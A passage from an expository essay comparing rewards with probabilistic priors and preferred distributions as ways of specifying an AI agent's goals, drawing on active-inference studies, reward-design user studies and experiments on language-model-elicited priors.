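This can make a failing plan look better than a successful one, because even a successful plan spends its first three moves away from the goal. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal square and 0.01 for each other square. The table gives the total risk over four moves. In the last column, each move has its own preferred square along a route the designer chose.

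| Plan | Same goal at every step | Intermediate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the designer's route | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| Reaches the goal by a route that differs in one square | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| Untried, all nine squares equally likely at each step | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Known to miss every preferred square | 18.4 | 18.4 |

With a single goal, the untried plan has the lowest risk even if it never reaches the goal. It rates well because the agent knows little about it, much as the reading programme with the smaller trial benefited from uncertainty. Trying the plan would correct the mistake. Torresan and colleagues describe the effect as a hidden drive to explore.

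Two other parts of the method limited the damage. The agents also judged plans by how well they explained past observations, which counted against unfamiliar plans. They chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step, so they could choose the correct move even when a failing plan ranked highest. The success rate fell when the failing plans together had a higher probability than the correct move.

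Torresan and colleagues suggest softer preferences as a remedy, but their results support this only weakly. Softer preferences would not help in the table's example. If the preference instead fell by a factor of e with each step away from the goal, the untried plan's lead over a successful one would grow slightly, from 6.3 to 6.8.

Intermediate goals solved the problem, but the agents that had them learned less about the effects of their moves. The agents without intermediate goals eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that knowing all six could make these agents more robust if a route became blocked, but did not test this. The experiment covered only one small grid with no obstacles.

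### Intermediate goals and reward shaping

Torresan and colleagues compare intermediate goals with *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards for progress to help an agent learn. They also compare soft and sharp preferences with frequent and rare rewards.

One form of reward shaping is safer than adding intermediate goals. It adds only rewards that cancel along every path, like the extra rewards that a robot cannot infer from a person's behaviour, so the best behaviour stays the same. Intermediate goals do not cancel, and in the table they raise the risk of an equally good route, relative to the designer's own route, from 0.3 to 4.9, although both routes reach the goal in four moves.

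The intermediate goals are therefore a proxy for reaching the corner. They worked because the designer already knew a correct route. On a larger problem, a designer who chose a poor route would give the agent a strong preference for following it. Rewarding each square along the route would have the same problem, so writing the goals as a preferred distribution restates this part of the failure in different terms.

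### Goals and exploration in one quantity

Defenders of active inference value it for combining goals and exploration. Sajid and colleagues argue that even an agent with no preferences among outcomes can value every plan for the information it provides. When they removed the reward from a simple game on a frozen lake, the active-inference agent still explored to improve its model. A standard reward learner did not, but a Bayesian one behaved much like the active-inference agent.

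Nuijten and colleagues showed the benefit of assigning value to information in a maze where an agent had to find a reward in one of two arms. A cue elsewhere showed which arm to choose. With three methods that assign value to information, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. With two methods that don't, one of which included a correction for optimism about luck, the agent never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes.

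A reward maximiser can also have a reason to visit the cue. If the correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, guessing yields 0 on average, while looking first yields 1. Wei points out that an ideal planner already accounts for this because it anticipates how future observations will change its choices. Standard active inference does not, and the information term partly makes up for that. Wei proves a tighter bound on lost reward for planners with this term, under assumptions that include a strong enough preference for the task. Adding the term to a planner that already anticipates its observations could make it gather too much information.

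The term also does not fully replace such planning. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains that the standard formula scores fixed sequences of actions and cannot represent different reactions to different observations. In the Reactivity Maze, Nuijten and colleagues found that a planner using fixed sequences visited the cue in 66% of episodes, compared with 100% for sophisticated inference.

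Even when one formula combines goals and exploration, someone must still decide how much each should count. Sajid and colleagues count the lack of a separate weight as an advantage, though they acknowledge that the sharpness of the agent's prior beliefs plays a similar role. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) makes the weight explicit. Its method estimates how much reward the agent must give up for useful information, and reduces the weight as the agent learns what it needs to know. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves that a sufficiently large weight on information leads the agent to the true model and limits its total loss, but warns that these guarantees can weaken if the model is misspecified.

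Sajid and colleagues also propose that agents could learn their preferences from the outcomes they reach, so that nobody has to write a reward. They acknowledge that an agent may then settle into behaviour that minimises reward. For instance, a delivery robot that lost most of its parcels during training could learn to prefer losing them.

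## Whether priors and likelihoods are easier to specify than rewards

The designer who set the preferred probability of delivery at 0.9 wanted every parcel delivered, but got a robot that preferred to lose one in ten. Writing the goal as a probability did not make it easier to state. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) say in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* that setting an agent's preferred distribution is the same problem as designing its reward. But the preferred distribution is one part of a probabilistic model, and the other parts may be easier to get right.

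### What the designer has to supply

Many parts of a model describe things that someone can measure. The school authority can estimate the noise in its small reading trials by running some of them twice. If the differences between paired runs have a variance of 18, each run has a noise variance of 9. The authority can then check whether its 90% intervals contain the later results about 90% of the time. If they don't, it can correct the noise variance without reconsidering how much it values better reading. A single score for each programme would combine the benefit, the noise and the value of reading, so nobody could tell which was wrong. A model can also represent uncertainty. Alice's robot could consider lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, whereas her written reward treated lava as exactly harmless.

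On the other hand, the designer has much more to specify, and still has to state the goal. The imitator in the box game needed to know the direction of a causal arrow, and the university needed to know the price of a certificate to set its lottery. A reinforcement learner given only a reward can learn how the world responds to its actions by trying them, as long as its mistakes are tolerable.

Some inputs may have no well-supported value. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that choosing a prior without information is arbitrary, and that admitting this can be more rational than acting on a prior anyway. The three lava weights are an example, since nothing Alice wrote or tested supports them.

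Leaving out an input doesn't always avoid the problem, though. An authority that ranks programmes by their raw estimates is still making an assumption about noise, because it treats every trial as equally precise.

### Moving numbers between the prior and the reward

Levine notes that a designer can move a prior over actions into the reward by adding T × log P(a) to the reward of each action a, so the amount to add depends on the temperature T. Suppose the courier's designer does this at temperature 1, and someone later lowers the temperature to 0.25.

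| | Main road | Side street | Unpaved track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with the prior moved into it | −2.36 | −2.39 | −3.00 |
| Posterior at temperature 1, either version | 40.0% | 38.9% | 21.1% |
| Posterior at temperature 0.25, prior kept separate | 0.4% | 8.4% | 91.2% |
| Posterior at temperature 0.25, prior moved into the reward | 50.9% | 45.2% | 3.9% |

Keeping the prior separate and moving it into the reward lead to the same behaviour at temperature 1 but very different behaviour under stronger optimisation, because the temperature does not change how two terms inside the reward trade off against each other. If the track is under water, the average true reward at temperature 0.25 is −2.83 with a separate prior and −1.59 with the prior in the reward. A designer who wants a habit of caution to persist under stronger optimisation should therefore write it as a reward.

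Preferences over outcomes can be converted into probabilities in the same way. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) aim to do without rewards altogether by writing Alice's preferences as probabilities of choices. Alice goes to one bar on 55% of evenings and to another on the rest. A reward maximiser who preferred the first bar would always go there, but they argue that Alice is not making a mistake, because on some evenings she wants loud music and on others she wants to read.

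Alice also wants to meet Bob, who has left his phone at home. Tolpin and Dobkin express this wish as the probability m that she would go to Bob's bar if she knew which one he had chosen and had no other reason to prefer either. If she believes that Bob will go to the first bar with probability b, their model gives

log-odds of the first bar = log(0.55/0.45) + (2b − 1) × log(m/(1 − m))

With b at 0.55 and m at 0.9, this is 0.20 + 0.1 × 2.20 = 0.42, so Alice goes to the first bar 60% of the time. A simpler model, which conditions on the meeting as though it had already happened, also gives 60%, but it cannot represent how much she wants to meet him. Tolpin and Dobkin point out that someone who cares only about meeting Bob should always go to the bar he visits more often, and in their model the probability of her doing so approaches 100% as m approaches 1.

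The two log-odds in the formula are rewards. An agent that chose bars with probability proportional to the exponential of expected reward would behave identically if it valued the first bar 0.20 more than the second and valued meeting Bob at 2.20. Tolpin and Dobkin derive this equivalence and conclude that rewards are an indirect way of writing probabilistic preferences, but the same algebra equally supports the opposite conclusion.

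A designer who specifies probabilities instead of rewards can ask people "How often would you go to Bob's bar?" and compare their answers with Alice's behaviour. Answers to "How much is meeting Bob worth?" can't be checked this way. But a frequency can also leave out what matters. In another of Tolpin and Dobkin's examples, Bob eats eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the others, and would be less happy with eggs every day. Drawing his breakfast at random with those frequencies would sometimes produce long runs of eggs. A reward that falls whenever he repeats a meal would also give him a varied diet, but without those runs.

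Their own sailing example still starts from costs. Each square costs 1 with the wind behind the boat and 4 when sailing upwind, and the model treats these costs as negative log-probabilities. Other things being equal, a move with the wind is therefore exp(3), or about 20, times as probable as a move upwind. The designer still has to choose the scale, and counting costs in half-units would have raised this factor to about 400.

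### Different beliefs and values, same choices

A person's choices are not enough to recover their beliefs and values separately. Wechsler's *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991) explains why, following a 1987 result by the statistician Herman Rubin. Rubin's weak axioms about what a rational person would choose from any set of options imply that the person ranks options by a weighted sum of utilities over the possible states of the world. But the weights need not be probabilities. Multiplying all the utilities within one state by the same positive number changes no choice made by someone who knows that state, so each weight is a prior probability times an arbitrary scale factor.

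For example, a warehouse robot can leave parcels in the yard, carry half of them inside or carry them all inside. Two designers describe the problem differently.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A: prior** | **20%** | **80%** | |
| Leave them | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| Carry in half | −5.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Carry in all | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Model B: prior** | **50%** | **50%** | |
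| Leave them | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Carry in half | −2.2 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Carry in all | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1 |

Model B multiplies the utilities in rain by 0.2/0.5 and those in dry weather by 0.8/0.5, which cancels the change in the prior, so any other option would also have the same expected utility in both models. A weather forecast would not distinguish the two models either, as long as both designers agreed on its reliability, because it would multiply the weight on rain by the same factor in each.

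*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* notes that infinitely many priors fit the same preferences. People usually single one out by assuming that a given result is worth the same in every state. Parcels the robot carries in are safe whatever the weather, so this assumption favours Model A. The choices cannot confirm the assumption, though. Model B would be right if, say, carrying parcels took the robot away from more valuable work on dry days.

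A rain gauge can distinguish between the two priors. If it rains on 20% of days, Model B's prior is wrong. Suppose the designer corrects that prior but keeps Model B's utilities. The expected utility is then −0.8 for leaving the parcels in the yard and −1.36 for carrying them all in, so the robot leaves them. If Model A's utilities are the true ones, the correction doubles the average loss from 1 to 2. Correcting a prior to match data is therefore safe only if the designer did not choose the utilities to compensate for the prior's error.

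### When a reweighted policy is a true posterior

Nobody ever observes the optimality variable, so no data can show that its likelihood is wrong. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks what changes if the agent conditions on a real variable instead, within a single fixed probability distribution. For a one-step choice and a real event z, the reweighted policy is the posterior given z exactly when

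r(a)/T − log Z = log(P(a | z) / P(a))

where Z is the normalising constant. The right-hand side is the *pointwise mutual information* between the action and the event, the logarithm of how many times as common the action is when z occurs as it is overall. In longer tasks, the value of what follows the action is added to the reward.

Let z be the event that the courier's parcel arrives on time. The posterior at temperature 1 is genuine if the three routes' on-time rates are in the ratio exp(−2) : exp(−1) : 1. For example, parcels might arrive on time 14% of the time by the main road, 37% by the side street and always by the track. About 24% of parcels would then be on time, and 21.1% of those would have come by the track.

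Requiring a real event greatly limits the designer's freedom. If the main road delivers 90% of parcels on time and the side street fewer, the rewards −2, −1 and 0 do not describe this event at any temperature. The event also fixes the temperature once the rewards are set. A temperature of 0.25 would need on-time rates proportional to 0.03%, 1.8% and 100%. With the original rates, that temperature would describe a different event, in which four independent parcels sent by the same route all arrive on time.

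The posterior also determines only the differences between rewards on the same kind of day, so the courier's routes do not show whether wet or dry days are better. Ortega adds a condition for designers who use the model both to choose routes given punctuality and to predict punctuality given the route. If the value of a situation depends only on what is known, not the order in which it became known, the rewards for one use constrain those for the other. In the example, knowing that a parcel was on time makes the track 4.2 times as probable, and knowing that it went by the track raises the probability of punctuality by the same factor.

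Within these limits, a reward becomes a claim about frequencies that someone could refute with a delivery log. But the designer still has to choose which event to count. If that event is on-time arrival, a parcel that arrives on time but soaking wet counts as a success, and records of arrival times would not show that the customer objected.

### How well people write rewards

In Booth, Knox and colleagues' *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. Participants wrote a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

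Under perfect optimisation, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The true score would have worked as a reward with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added something to it.

Most errors came from treating the reward as a rating of each state. One participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, as a middling state, and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 each time. Of the participants, 83% rated states this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

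Participants also fitted their rewards to their algorithms. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, changing only the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 left almost no relation between the two rankings of 5,196 rewards by true score (a rank correlation of 0.07). In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A reward tuned this way can depend on the rest of the system, as Model B's utilities depended on its wrong prior.

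People can test a reward before using it, but only against someone's judgement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward's ranking of possible behaviours with a person's ranking and scores their agreement from −1 to 1. In its driving example, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher, so the comparison would expose the problem. At that crash rate, the penalty would have to exceed 90 to reverse the reward's ranking.

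In a study of 11 practitioners choosing between rewards for the hunger-and-thirst task, access to this number raised the success rate by 41%. The study was small and did not test writing a reward.

Language models now write rewards too. A *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes one method in which GPT-4 turned written goals into reward code. The resulting rewards matched or beat those of human experts on many robotics tasks, although the first version of the code could contain bugs. Another method added an evolutionary search and beat human-written rewards on most of the complex tasks tested, but it required a very large amount of computation. The search needs a score to decide which rewards to keep, so somebody must already have a measure of success. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines how rewards written by language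 models become misspecified and proposes a diagnostic procedure for catching the errors during refinement. Its generated rewards generally lack the form of shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

Demonstrations can replace a written goal. Shin and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs to predict what an expert would see next. The agent's reward then included the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the next observation. This helped most on a task where a car must first drive away from its goal to gain enough speed to climb a hill. There, the learned preference worked about as well as directly copying the expert, while a fixed preference for the goal taught the agent little. On a pole-balancing task, direct copying did better. The learned distribution describes what experts usually see, including things they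 only tolerate, so it does not avoid the errors that come from a wrong model of human choice.

### How well people and language models write priors

Statisticians have long interviewed experts to obtain priors. *Distribird* (2026), which describes a system that builds priors from published research, divides existing methods into formal interview protocols and methods that estimate the prior from data. Earlier studies cited in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) found that experts can be overconfident. Protocols such as SHELF record how the experts reached their judgements. In recent experiments, researchers have replaced the experts with language models.

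In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and work. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. Each answer had to include a 95% interval, but the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning did not consistently help. On one American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%.

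The errors were systematic enough to correct with data. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the answers and measured each error as a multiple of the stated interval's width. If 95% of those errors were at most three times the stated width, an estimate of 40% with an interval 4 points wide would get a new interval of 28% to 52%. This procedure, *conformal prediction*, brought coverage close to the intended 95% for most groups of answers. It widens the intervals but does not change the estimates.

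Other studies also found overconfidence. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), models correctly suggested the direction of associations, but their moderately informative priors were often too confident. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, every model's 95% intervals for the effect of a treatment contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

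Zou and Liu tested whether such priors improve predictions. They asked a language model how strongly each input should affect an outcome, centred a prior on its answers, and fitted a statistical model with that prior to 20 examples. They compared the result with the best of several standard priors centred on zero. On 18 problems selected by a fixed rule, the language model's prior reduced the prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4% in six cases and increased it by 8.8% to 57% in four. In the other eight, the error changed little. Most of the tests used a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

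The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer, because the answers shared their errors. Errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and vendors. Much of the shared error arose because the models gave each input's effect alone, when the formula needed its effect with the other inputs held fixed. Anyone who treated the 20 answers as independent evidence would become confident in the wrong value.

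Using data to set the prior's spread or weight could limit the damage. On an air-quality problem, the prior raised the error by 17.5% when the language model also supplied its spread, but by only 4.3% when the 20 examples determined the spread. A mixture that used the data to weight the prior stayed within 7.5% of the better alternative in every external test. The errors of Booth and colleagues' participants can't be corrected in a comparable way unless somebody already knows the true score.

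None of these studies asked the same people to write both a reward and a prior for the same problem, and the studies define failure differently. In Booth and colleagues' study, a reward failed if it led to the wrong behaviour in any layout, while in Hobor and colleagues' study, an interval failed if it did not contain the true value. The evidence shows that people and language models make mistakes in both tasks, and that errors in a prior about measurable facts are easier to find and reduce.

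### What can be checked before deployment

A designer can therefore ask of each part of a model what evidence would reveal an error in it.

| Part of the model | Evidence available before deployment | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in measurements | Repeated measurements | Conditions in which nobody has measured |
| How the world responds to actions | Predictions on held-out trials | States that only stronger optimisation reaches |
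| Prior over facts | Recorded frequencies | Events too rare to appear in the records |
| Prior over actions | Recorded behaviour | Actions that people avoid but an imitator allows |
| Causal structure | Experiments that set a variable | Causes that nobody varied |
| Model of other people | Their past choices | Options they overlooked and reactions to the new system |
| Likelihood of success, or preferred distribution | People's judgements of outcomes | Outcomes nobody thought to judge |

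The first three rows are the best case for probabilistic models, because the models' errors show up as wrong predictions. Even there, a model with a good average score can have errors that an optimiser will find, as happened with the proteins far from the training data. Comparing predictions with data also cannot reveal a bias that the data share. Zou and Liu warn that a prior reflecting historical discrimination in house prices would pass such a check if the recorded prices reflected the same discrimination.

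Identifying causal structure requires experiments, as the box game showed. Past choices only partly test a model of other people. The robot could not learn from them why nobody chose C, and the university could not observe how applicants would respond to a rule before announcing it.

The likelihood of success, like a reward, has to be checked against what people want. If success is a real event, such as a parcel arriving on time, the designer can learn from records how often each action leads to it. But the designer can test whether that event is what people want only by asking them or watching what they choose. Setting the temperature requires similar evidence, because the designer needs some examples of what a score was supposed to measure to decide how far to trust it.
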